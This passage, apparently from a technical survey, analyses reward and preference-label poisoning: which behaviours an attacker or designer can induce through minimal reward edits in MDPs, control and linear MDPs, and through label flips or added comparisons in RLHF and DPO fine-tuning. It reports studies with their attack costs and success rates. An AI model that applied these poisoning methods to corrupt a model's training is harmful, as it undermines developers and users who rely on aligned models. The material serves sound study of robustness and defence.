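Ma and colleagues proved that a designer who can change every reward separately can make any deterministic policy optimal in a finite MDP. One way is to set the reward to ε for the target action in each state and to zero for every other action. Deviating once then lowers the agent's return by exactly ε in every state, whatever the transition probabilities, because the agent can earn the same rewards from the next step on.

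Most restrictions on the edit remove this guarantee. In the two-state example, making the agent move in both states requires changing at least one reward by 0.5 or more, so a designer who may change each reward by at most 0.4 can't do it. Zhang and Parkes's payments for being in a state couldn't make the agent do this either, however large they were. A third restriction, common in practice, is that the designer can change the reward only by adjusting a few numbers it depends on.

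### Rewards built from features

Suppose a robot can stand still, move at half speed or move at full speed. Its reward is a weight $w$ times its speed, so the three actions have features of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the owner can change only $w$. Full speed is best if $w$ is positive, standing still is best if $w$ is negative, and all three tie if $w$ is zero. No value of $w$ makes half speed strictly best, because its reward is always the average of the other two, which can't exceed both of them.

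The smallest edit that makes half speed optimal sets the weight to zero, which makes everything else optimal too. If half speed must beat the alternatives by a margin, no edit works. Adding intermediate speeds wouldn't help, because even with 100 different speeds, only the slowest and the fastest can be the unique best.

With several features, some choice of weights makes an action strictly best exactly when its feature vector is not a weighted average of the other actions' vectors. This applies to features the rule that only a corner can be a unique optimum. For a whole policy, the vector contains the expected discounted total of each feature. If half speed led somewhere that the other speeds didn't, its totals might no longer lie between theirs, so some choice of weights could make it strictly best.

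### Which control rules can a quadratic loss produce?

Linear-quadratic control restricts the form of the reward in a different way. The state is a list of numbers, such as a vehicle's position and velocity. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise. The controller minimizes a quadratic loss, which in one dimension is

$$\tfrac12 m s^2 + q s + \tfrac12 n a^2 + c, \qquad m \ge 0,\; n > 0.$$

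The best action is then always a linear function of the state, $a = Ks + k$, so no loss of this form can produce a rule such as "brake only within a meter of the wall".

Many linear rules are out of reach too. Take a cart whose position changes by exactly the action, so that $s' = s + a$ apart from noise. The optimal $K$ satisfies

$$K = -\frac{\gamma X}{n + \gamma X}, \qquad X = m + \gamma (1 + K) X,$$

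where $X \ge 0$ measures how steeply future losses rise as the cart moves away from its resting point. The second equation is a simple case of the Riccati equation. Since $n$ is positive, $K$ must be greater than −1 and at most 0. A value of −0.5 moves the cart halfway to its resting point at each step. A value of 0.5 would push it away faster and faster, and −1.5 would make it overshoot every time. No permitted loss makes either rule optimal.

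Ma and colleagues note that a linear rule is reachable only if it comes from solving the Riccati equation for some permitted loss. In their attack on such a controller, they therefore choose the target by writing down a loss function and solving for its optimal rule. Fixing $K$ and $k$ makes the equations linear in the remaining unknowns, much as fixing a policy does in an MDP. The learner's fitting step is still hard to handle because it searches only among permitted losses. They replace it with a stricter condition that makes the problem convex, although the resulting edit may be larger than necessary.

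One experiment tested the attack on a simulated vehicle that moves in a plane. The learner used data from 400 steps of random driving to estimate the vehicle's dynamics and the loss. With the original rewards, it learned to drive to the point (0, 0) and stop. The attacker wanted it to stop near (0, 1) instead. An edit with an L2 norm of 0.73 achieved this, compared with a norm of 112.94 for the original rewards. The typical change was about 0.04 per step, and the typical reward was about 5.6. Under the L1 norm, the attacker changed only 10 of the 400 rewards, by a total of 5.44.

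The new rule had nearly the same $K$ as the old one. The main difference was a constant force of 1.35, which cancels the pull toward the origin when the vehicle is at (0, 1). The experiment shows that a small edit can change the vehicle's destination. But if no quadratic loss produces a particular rule, the attacker could not produce it by changing the rewards, however large the change.

### What if the attacker pays throughout training?

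An edit may exist and still be too expensive to maintain. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study an attacker who intercepts rewards while an agent learns. Training lasts $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and the attacker's cost is

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big| r_{h,t} - \hat r_{h,t} \big|,$$

where $r_{h,t}$ is the true reward for the action the agent took and $\hat r_{h,t}$ is the reward it received.

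Unlike the norm of a single edit, this measure counts a change every time the agent encounters it. In the garden example, lowering the lawn's reward by 1.1 or adding a bonus of 1.1 for the path makes the robot take the path, and both edits have the same L1 size. If the robot makes 10,000 deliveries and tries the lawn on 200 of them while learning, the penalty adds up to 220 and the bonus to 10,780. Rakhsha and colleagues also favored edits like the penalty, which leave the target's own rewards unchanged, because of their smaller total.

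When rewards depend on features, such an edit may not exist. In a linear MDP, each action in each state has a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features. The reward at step $h$ is $\phi(s,a) \cdot \theta_h$, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features, which makes the Q-values linear too. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues look for new weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ by solving

$$\begin{aligned}
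\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger} \quad & \epsilon \\
\text{subject to} \quad & Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \epsilon \quad \text{for } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s), \\
& \phi(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \cdot \theta_h^\dagger = \phi(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \cdot \theta_h, \\
& \|\theta_h^\dagger\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}.
\end{aligned}$$

The Q-values use the new weights, and the first two conditions apply in every state that the target policy visits at step $h$. The program is convex and finds the largest margin by which the target policy can outperform the alternatives while its own rewards stay the same and the weights stay bounded.

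A no-regret learner's average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero as training continues. A target is attackable if the attacker can make any such learner follow it in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than $T$. One theorem states that a target is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^* > 0$.

The robot with three speeds shows how this differs from asking whether any edit works:

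| Target | Original weight | Weights that make the target strictly best | ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 1 | any negative weight | 0.5 |
| Half speed | 1 | none | −0.5 |
| Full speed | −1 | any positive weight | −1 |

Standing still earns zero reward under any weight, so the attacker can induce it by making the weight negative, without changing its reward. The attacker can also induce full speed, but any change in the weight changes the reward for full speed too. The attacker would therefore have to keep altering the reward the robot receives for as long as it behaved as intended.

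### Why does the sign of the margin decide the matter?

If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker uses the new weights to calculate the rewards for deviations and leaves the target's rewards unchanged. This looks to the learner like an ordinary environment in which the target is best by at least $\epsilon^*$. Every deviation adds at least $\epsilon^*$ to the learner's regret, its total shortfall from the best policy, so the number of deviations is at most the regret divided by $\epsilon^*$. Each deviation requires the attacker to change the rewards by only a bounded amount.

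Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues analyze this for a version of LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that fits linear Q-values by least squares and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the attacker's cost grows at most as $T^{3/4}/\epsilon^*$, so training for 16 times as long raises this bound only eightfold.

To prove the converse, suppose an attack succeeds while its total change to the rewards grows more slowly than $T$. The agent takes the target actions in almost every episode, so the average distortion of their rewards shrinks to zero and the learner estimates their values correctly. It must also estimate that the alternatives are no better, or it would switch. These estimates give a solution of the program with a margin of at least zero, so such an attack is impossible when $\epsilon^*$ is negative. A margin of exactly zero is not enough either, because a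 successful attack has to make the target strictly best.

The impossibility proof covers only LSVI-UCB. One counterexample is enough for the theorem, because a target is attackable only if it can be induced in every no-regret learner. But a negative margin doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail against other learners.

The program can also handle an attacker who accepts several actions in each state, if all the acceptable policies visit the same states. Otherwise, the learner might prefer an acceptable policy that leads to states where the attack doesn't work. In that case, the attacker has to solve the program separately for each policy. The same difficulty arises when a designer forbids a behavior and must choose a replacement.

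### Tests on learned features

Few realistic environments are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features that make rewards and transitions approximately linear. They applied it to FrozenLake, a grid world, and to three control tasks. In the control tasks, the attacker wanted a simulated two-legged runner to go backward, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. The researchers obtained each target policy by training an agent on a modified reward.

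Training CTRL involves randomness, so different runs on the same task gave different features. Some of the resulting linear MDPs had a positive margin and others didn't. For each task, the researchers collected 100 of each kind, stopping training early and tuning settings by hand to get enough of both. They then attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes.

They tested two predictions. The first was that the attacker's cost would taper off, which they tested by fitting a straight line to the cumulative cost early in training and checking whether later values stayed below it. The second was that the learner would show the target behavior, such as a negative average speed for the runner. The table gives the percentage of cases that matched each prediction.

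| Task | ε* > 0: cost tapered off | ε* > 0: target behavior appeared | ε* ≤ 0: cost did not taper off | ε* ≤ 0: target behavior did not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Runner (Half-Cheetah) | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The margin predicted the outcome well, but the left half of the table is stronger evidence than the right half. A successful attack proves that success was possible. In the cases with no positive margin, the researchers ran the attack derived from their own program, and its failure doesn't rule out success by another attack. Stopping CTRL early may also have produced some poor features, which might make the target behavior hard to learn regardless of the margin.

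The same runner could be attackable with one set of learned features and robust with another, so the result depends on the features as much as on the task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that there may be no guarantee for the original environment, which is often not linear. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who could change the runner's rewards without respecting the learned features.

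They also tested how sensitive the margin is to errors, using synthetic linear MDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 features. When the original margin was more than 0.1 from zero, adding noise to the reward weights changed its sign in at most 2% of cases. When the margin was closer to zero, the classification was right in 98% of cases without noise but only 60% at the highest noise level. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the sign, but even a little noise in the features often did. Relying on a negative margin for protection therefore requires accurate features above all.

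### Partial targets with limited control

Sometimes a designer can adjust only some coefficients and cares about only part of the outcome. Buchheim and Duer study linear programs where both are true. The designer sets a few parameters, within limits given by linear inequalities, and each objective coefficient is a linear function of those parameters. Several coefficients can therefore depend on the same parameter, as all three rewards did in the speed example.

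Deciding whether any permitted setting works is again easy for a complete target. If the target specifies only one variable, the problem is again NP-complete, even if the constraints are fixed and only the objective can change.

We can restate the problem used in their proof as a story. An agent has $n$ projects and can do each one in way A or way B. For each project $i$, the designer chooses a number $x_i$ between 0 and 1. The agent then gets a reward of $x_i$ for way A or $1 - x_i$ for way B. The agent can also abandon all the projects for a single reward of $n - \tfrac14$. The designer only wants to keep the agent from abandoning the projects, and doesn't care which way it does each one.

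The projects can match the single payment only if the better way of doing each one pays at least ¾. Every $x_i$ must therefore be at least ¾ or at most ¼, which makes it in effect a yes or a no. The limits on the designer's choices include conditions such as

$$x_1 + (1 - x_2) + x_3 \ge 1.$$

If all three terms were at most ¼, their sum would be too small, so at least one must be ¾ or more. This condition means "project 1 is a yes, project 2 is a no, or project 3 is a yes". Deciding whether any set of answers satisfies a list of such conditions is 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. If the designer had specified A or B for every project, there would be no combination to search for.

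The problem stays manageable when the target leaves only a few variables open. If the constraints are equations in nonnegative variables, Buchheim and Duer's method solves at most one linear program for each subset of the open variables. The limit is 1,024 linear programs for ten open variables, but more than $10^{15}$ for 50. The one-variable problem is NP-complete whether the designer needs one of the best solutions to meet the target or all of them.

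They also prove that when linear inequalities describe the acceptable outcomes, there is a short proof that a permitted edit works whenever one does. Unless NP equals coNP, there isn't always a short proof when no permitted edit works. A designer who fails to find a permitted edit for a partial target may therefore have no practical way to show that none exists.

### What can a designer do when the features are too few?

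When the target behavior is fully specified and the reward is built from features, a mixture of rival behaviors provides a short proof whenever no permitted edit can produce the target. Suppose a robot's reward consists of a penalty per minute and a penalty per meter of grass crossed, and the owner can adjust both penalties but can't turn them into bonuses.

| Route | Minutes | Meters of grass |
|---|---|---|
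| Straight across the lawn | 2 | 10 |
| Across one corner | 6 | 6 |
| Around by the path | 8 | 0 |

The owner wants the robot to cut across the corner, perhaps because that route passes the mailbox. Choosing between the other two routes by a coin flip would take 5 minutes and cross 5 meters of grass on average, less of both than the corner route. So unless both penalties are zero, at least one of the other routes beats the corner. The corner route could be best only if the reward favored taking more time and crossing more grass.

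The mixture also shows that the reward has no feature representing the mailbox. Adding a feature for passing the mailbox would solve the problem. If the owner wants to minimize the total change in reward during training, it would be better to penalize a feature that is zero on the target route and positive on the others, because the robot would stop incurring the penalty once it had learned the route.

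A reward model that scores a language model's answers as a weighted sum of fixed features has the same limitation. If the features of a good answer are an average of the features of worse ones, no reweighting can make the good answer score higher than all of them. Adding features makes more behaviors reachable, including those that an attacker or a labeling error might produce.

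## What is the smallest edit when a language model is fine-tuned?

Developers who fine-tune a language model on a reward usually subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model, the model they started with, so the ideal model doesn't simply maximize reward. It still gives many different answers, and a reward edit changes their probabilities gradually. A simple formula gives the edit that produces a given target, so no solver is needed.

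### The reference model, reweighted

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a complete answer, which we treat as a single action. Fine-tuning looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second average is the KL divergence. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the new model more often gives answers that the reference model rarely gave. The strength τ, which many papers write as β, sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model.

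The penalty protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that had already learned mathematics and were then trained on a reward for chat. Without a penalty, one model's chat score rose from −12.9 to 74.0, but its average accuracy in mathematics fell from 45.9% to 4.1%. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also justify the penalty on the grounds that a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from.

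Not everyone uses the penalty. *FG-ExPO* (2026) notes that GRPO, a popular training algorithm, keeps τ fixed, while a variant called DAPO drops the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength depends on the subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

To find the ideal model for one prompt, consider moving a little probability from one answer to another. Extra probability on answer $y$ changes the objective at the rate

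$$r(x,y) - \tau\,\big(1 + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

If two answers had different rates, moving probability to the one with the higher rate would improve the objective. At the optimum the rates must therefore be equal, which gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big).$$

The ideal model multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/τ), then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a prior belief, the reference model, on evidence provided by the reward. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Kappen and Todorov had found the same form in control theory by 2007, and language model researchers largely rediscovered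 it. Real training only approximates this ideal, because nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt.

### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms turns the formula around. If $\pi^\dagger$ is the target model, the reward that makes it optimal is

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^\dagger(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The offset $c(x)$ can be any number for each prompt. It changes the reward of every answer to that prompt by the same amount, so it favors none of them.

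For an exact optimizer, the rewards that suit a target policy form a cone, but here they can differ only by an offset. Doubling every reward never changes what an exact optimizer does, but here it has the same effect as halving τ, so the model favors high-reward answers more strongly. An edit's size is therefore meaningful only relative to τ.

Suppose the current reward already has an optimal model $\pi^0$. Subtracting its reward from the target's removes the reference model from the formula:

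$$\text{edit} = \tau \log \frac{\pi^\dagger(y \mid x)}{\pi^0(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

To find the smallest edit, we only have to choose the offset for each prompt. The best offset makes the average change zero under L2, the median change zero under L1, and the largest increase and largest decrease equal in size under L-infinity.

The formula also applies to models trained without an explicit reward. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) restates a result of Rafailov and colleagues that any fine-tuned model is optimal for a reward equal to τ times its log-ratio to the reference model. Given two versions of a model, a developer can therefore calculate the reward edit that would turn the first into the second under ideal training, even if the second was trained to imitate examples.

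*Reward Advancement* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2019) solved a similar inverse problem for people who make several decisions in a row, such as passengers choosing buses and trains. It assumes that a passenger picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's Q-value, so better options are more likely but not certain. There is again a formula for the added rewards that produce a target policy, with one free number for each state. These free numbers become a reward-shaping term when the Q-values are converted into rewards, so infinitely many choices of added rewards produce the same policy.

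Wu and colleagues then choose the cheapest solution within limits on each payment. The limits matter because some targets, such as getting every car owner to take the bus, would be far too expensive. In their example, a direct bus trip has a reward of 4 and a trip by bus and subway has a reward of 1. Adding 3 to the second reward splits passengers evenly between the two trips. Adding 1 to the first and 4 to the second has the same effect but costs more. They tested the method on six months of public transit data from Shenzhen.

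### How much does it take to make a behavior rare?

Suppose a model opens with flattery in 20% of its answers to some prompt, and its developers want to reduce this to 0.1%. They set τ to 0.1 and lower the reward of every flattering answer by δ. This multiplies the odds of flattery, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else, by exp(−δ/τ). The odds have to fall from 0.25 to about 0.001, so

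$$\delta = 0.1 \times \log \frac{0.2/0.8}{0.001/0.999} \approx 0.55.$$

The developers could also lower the rewards of the flattering answers by 0.28 and raise the rewards of all the others by 0.28. This is the smallest possible L-infinity edit, because if no reward changes by more than δ, the odds can change by at most a factor of exp(2δ/τ), and any δ below 0.28 makes that factor too small for the change they want.

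| Probability of flattery after the edit | Reduction relative to other answers | L-infinity size if the others also rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 0.01% | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 0.0001% | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

Once the behavior is rare, making it ten times rarer requires a further reward change of about 0.23, which is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 10. No finite edit reduces its probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal model gives every action some probability if the reference model does. A developer who wants to forbid a behavior therefore has to choose a rate and make the behavior rarer than that.

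The same reduction has different effects on different prompts. On a prompt where the model flatters 90% of the time, lowering the reward for flattery by 0.55 still leaves flattery in 3.5% of answers, and reaching 0.1% takes a reduction of 0.91. A single penalty for all prompts therefore has to be large enough for the prompt where the model flatters most often.

Making a rare answer common can take a larger edit. Suppose the reference model writes an answer of 100 tokens (words and word fragments, written one at a time), and each token has a probability of one half. The whole answer then has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Raising that to one half requires a reward increase of 6.9, more than twelve times the reduction that made flattery rare.

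Forbidding a behavior was hard in a general MDP because the designer had to choose a replacement policy. In fine-tuning, the developers can apply a uniform penalty to flattery, and the reference model and current reward then determine the replacement. Every answer without flattery becomes about 1.25 times as likely as before. But the developers lose this advantage if they require the smallest L1 edit. Suppose the flattery comes in 1,000 different wordings. Lowering the reward of each by 0.55 has an L1 size of about 550. The developers could instead take one plain answer that the model gives 10% of the time and raise its reward by 0.76. This edit has an L1 size of only 0.76 and also cuts flattery to 0.1%, but the model then gives that one answer 99.6% of the time.

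### Gradual change instead of jumps

Suppose two answers have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. An exact optimizer always gives the first answer, but if the second answer's reward is raised by 0.02, it always gives the second. With τ = 0.1, the ideal model gives the first answer 52.5% of the time before this edit and 47.5% after it.

Xu proves a general limit on how much a reward change can alter the behavior of an agent that gets a bonus for randomness. The limit also applies with a KL penalty, because the penalty is equivalent to that bonus plus a fixed term, $\tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, added to the reward. If each answer counts as a single action and no reward changes by more than δ, the probability of any behavior changes by at most δ/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, reward errors of up to 0.01 can therefore change how often the model flatters by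 at most 5 percentage points.

This protection weakens as τ shrinks. At τ = 0.001, the model gives the answer with reward 1.00 about 99.995% of the time, almost as often as an exact optimizer would. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if the network can't represent the ideal model exactly, a small τ can push training toward a few high-reward answers and away from the reference model's variety. The edit needed to change a behavior also shrinks in proportion to τ, so when the penalty is weak, a smaller edit is enough to correct the model or disturb it.

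### When only the labels can change

Often no one writes the reward of a language model by hand. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big)}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose each of two answers half the time if their rewards are equal. If one answer's reward is higher by 0.55, people choose it 63% of the time.

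In the flattery example, if people had no preference between flattering and plain answers, training would leave flattery at the reference model's rate of 20%. If 63% of them favored the plain answers, a change of 13 labels in every hundred, the ideal model would flatter only 0.1% of the time. The effect is this large because dividing by τ = 0.1 multiplies every reward difference by ten in the model's log-probabilities.

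Rafailov and colleagues propose direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model. It replaces each reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with τ times the log-ratio of the new model to the reference model. The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown offset cancels. Training adjusts the language model directly to predict people's choices as well as possible.

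Someone who can edit only the labels faces a problem with three levels. The labels determine the reward model, the reward model determines the language model, and the editor wants to reach a target language model by changing as few labels as possible. The log-ratio formula removes one level by giving the reward that would produce the target model. The editor still has to find the fewest label changes that make the reward model learn that reward.

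In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) study this problem to find out how much harm an untrustworthy annotator could do. They first assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training adjusts only the weights. They treat each label as the share of annotators who prefer one answer, so it can take any value from 0 to 1.

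With fixed features, the labels affect the fitted weights only through one total for each feature. This total is the sum, over all comparisons, of the difference in that feature between the two answers times the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. Labels with the same totals produce the same reward model. Keeping the totals fixed imposes linear constraints on the labels, so finding the smallest label change is a convex program.

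Suppose a reward model's only feature is politeness, and in each of 100 comparisons one answer is more polite than the other by the same amount. The reward model then depends only on how many votes the polite answers get. If a careless annotator wrongly adds ten votes for them and wrongly removes six, the result is the same as if the annotator had only added four. With 100 independent features, one for each comparison, the errors can't cancel because each label affects a different feature.

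Kusaka and colleagues turn this into bounds. Let $d$ list the label changes in some existing plan, and let $Pd$ be the part of $d$ that affects the reward model. With $n$ features, $P$ projects the list onto a space of at most $n$ dimensions. Any other changes $z$ with the same effect satisfy

$$\|z\|_1 \;\ge\; \frac{\|Pd\|_2^2}{\max_i |(Pd)_i|}.$$

This is the dual-norm formula for one rival again, with $\|Pd\|_2^2$ in place of the gap. Having the same effect means $Pz = Pd$, so $Pd \cdot z = \|Pd\|_2^2$. The upper bound is never worse than the original plan.

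If the comparisons far outnumber the features, $Pd$ can be much smaller than $d$, so an attacker might get the same result by changing far fewer labels. In tests on synthetic data, this reduction appeared once there were about five comparisons per feature. A developer who judges the risk by how many labels a known attack changes may therefore underestimate it.

Adding features doesn't reduce the number of label changes needed to produce a reward that the original features could already express. Kusaka and colleagues prove this by comparing two fixed feature sets that can both express the reward. If the first set's feature differences include everything the second can represent, producing the reward takes at least as many label changes with the first set as with the second.

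### Do the savings survive real fine-tuning?

Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that changes 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. They calculated a smaller set of label changes meant to do the same thing, and trained three language models with DPO at τ = 0.1. The last two columns show how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

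| Dataset and model | Reduction in changed labels | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, fewer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

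The savings were larger on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907, and this fits the theory. There was no saving on a third dataset, where the 3,056 training comparisons were fewer than the 3,072 features of even the smallest model.

The fixed-feature theory predicts that the effect will stay the same, since the smaller set of changes should produce the same reward model. On HH-RLHF, however, the effect shrank in all three models. In Phi-3.5-mini it halved although only 30% fewer labels changed, so each changed label had less effect on average. Two of the theory's assumptions did not hold, because DPO trained the whole network, including its features, and the calculated shares had to be converted to whole labels.

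When the features can change too, several reward models may fit the same labels equally well, and the starting point of training can determine which one results. Kusaka and colleagues can then bound only the number of changes needed to make the target reward possible. A defender can still use this lower bound, but an attacker who makes that many changes is not guaranteed to succeed.

### Whole labels

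Most comparisons in a dataset have a single label, so a change can only reverse it or leave it alone. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study these reversals for DPO on a fixed dataset in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They assume a log-linear model, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the original training loss at the target's weights. It measures how strongly the existing data and the penalties pull training away from the target. Training ends at the target only if the label changes cancel $g$. In a log-linear model, reversing a given label shifts the gradient by the same vector whatever the weights are. The problem is therefore to find the fewest reversals whose vectors add up to $-g$.

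Even deciding whether any selection works is NP-hard in general. Allowing fractions of labels made the problem convex, much as allowing fractions of a parcel makes packing easy. But lower bounds are still cheap to compute. Each feature vector has a length of at most 1, so reversing one label shifts the gradient by at most 2τ, and

$$\text{number of changed labels} \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|_2}{2\tau}.$$

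If $g$ has a length of 10 and τ is 0.1, at least 50 labels have to change. Fifty changes are enough only if every shift has the maximum length and points in exactly the right direction.

Yang and colleagues give a stronger bound for datasets whose comparisons differ from one another. Let $B$ be the length of the largest shift and μ the largest similarity between any two shifts, measured as the absolute cosine of the angle between them. No set of $K$ changes can reach the target if

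$$\|g\|_2^2 \;>\; B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

With $B = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the minimum rises from 50 to 154. A dataset that passes this test for some $K$ is safe no matter which $K$ labels an attacker reverses. Failing the test doesn't prove that an attack exists. The guarantee requires fixed features, because when training updates every layer, the shift from a reversed label usually varies with the weights.

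### Adding comparisons

Adding new comparisons to the old ones can also change the training signal. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) bound how many added comparisons are necessary or sufficient to bring a model close to a target. They cover both DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method that trains a separate reward model first. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, that policies are log-linear, and that whoever adds the comparisons can find pairs of answers with any required difference in features.

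For DPO, the lower bound comes from a balance of forces. Let $D$ be the distance between the target's weights and the reference model's. The loss in their analysis includes a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} D^2$, which pulls the weights back toward the reference model, while the comparisons can push them away. A comparison's push fades as the model comes to agree with its label. If $z$ is the score margin by which the model favors the labeled answer, that comparison contributes $z/(1+e^z)$ to the balance, which is never more than about 0.278. The penalty's side of the balance is $\lambda D^2$, so

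$$\text{total number of comparisons} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda D^2}{0.278}.$$

Subtracting the number of existing comparisons from the total gives a lower bound on how many someone must add. Accepting a model near the target, instead of the target itself, reduces $D$ slightly. Doubling the distance to the target quadruples the total.

For RLHF, the corresponding penalty applies to the reward model's weights. If both methods use the same features, those weights only have to reach a length of $\tau D$, because the required reward is $\tau$ times the log-ratio. With $\lambda = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $D = 50$, DPO needs at least 9,000 comparisons, while 90 are enough for RLHF when starting from an empty dataset.

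Existing data makes both bounds less informative. In this example, the lower bound for DPO disappears once the existing dataset has 9,000 comparisons. The upper bound for RLHF grows here by about 36 for every existing comparison, because the old comparisons still push the learned reward toward the old one. That makes it far too large to give a realistic estimate of the risk.

Nika and colleagues conclude that the farther the target is from the reference model, the more DPO tends to stay near the reference compared with RLHF. This is because, as calculated above, DPO's extra penalty on a given change in behavior is $1/\tau^2$ times as large as RLHF's at the same λ, or 100 times when τ is 0.1. The original DPO loss proposed by Rafailov and colleagues has no such penalty. Its λ is zero, so the lower bound vanishes and the result gives no reason to expect the same protection.

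## Do computed edits work in real training runs?

Some computed edits work on learned agents. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues redirected nearly all the neural-network agents that their criterion marked as attackable. Kusaka and colleagues still got language models to write longer answers after reducing the number of label changes, though the increase was often smaller than the theory implied. Both groups could measure the behavior they wanted, and they tested for it in settings much like those used in training.

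A computed edit depends on four assumptions:

- Training ends at or near the behavior that maximizes the edited reward.
- The designer knows what the agent can do and what each action leads to.
- Whatever assigns the reward can tell the wanted behavior from the unwanted one.
- The agent's behavior outside training follows from the reward used in training.

### Does training reach the optimum?

A learning agent changes its policy gradually, so training may stop before the optimal behavior appears. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that deep reinforcement learning moves from simple policies that perform badly to complex ones that perform well. In its gridworld experiment, performance improved in sudden steps. A designer who stops training between two steps gets the policy of that stage, even if the edited reward makes a different policy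 optimal.

The starting policy matters too. Suppose a model gives one of two answers and has an adjustable score for each, which it turns into probabilities in the usual way. It learns by plain gradient ascent on its average reward, without a KL penalty. If the better answer has probability $p$ and leads by Δ in reward, the logarithm of its odds grows at the rate

$$2\Delta\, p\,(1-p).$$

When $p$ is small, the model rarely gives the better answer and so learns little from it. Starting from $p_0$, the time until both answers are equally likely is

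$$\frac{1}{2\Delta}\left[\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 2\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

For rare answers the first term dominates, so if the training time is fixed, the reward lead has to grow almost in proportion to $1/p_0$. In the ideal model with a KL penalty, the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the odds. The table shows both leads, each scaled to equal 1 at a starting probability of 10%.

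| Starting probability | Lead needed in a fixed training time | Lead needed by the ideal model with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 76 | 3.1 |

The KL formula can therefore greatly understate the edit needed to make a rare behavior common in a short run. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Some algorithms depend less on the starting probability because they rescale their updates.

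Xu tested whether a small reward change can have a large effect on a real model with 72 billion parameters. The model trained on prompts about safety, human values and general topics, with a separate reward model for each category. Two runs differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model, but the resulting models scored quite differently on safety and values benchmarks. In a third run, Xu kept the first run's reward models but removed about 200 ambiguous prompts, and the scores again changed substantially.

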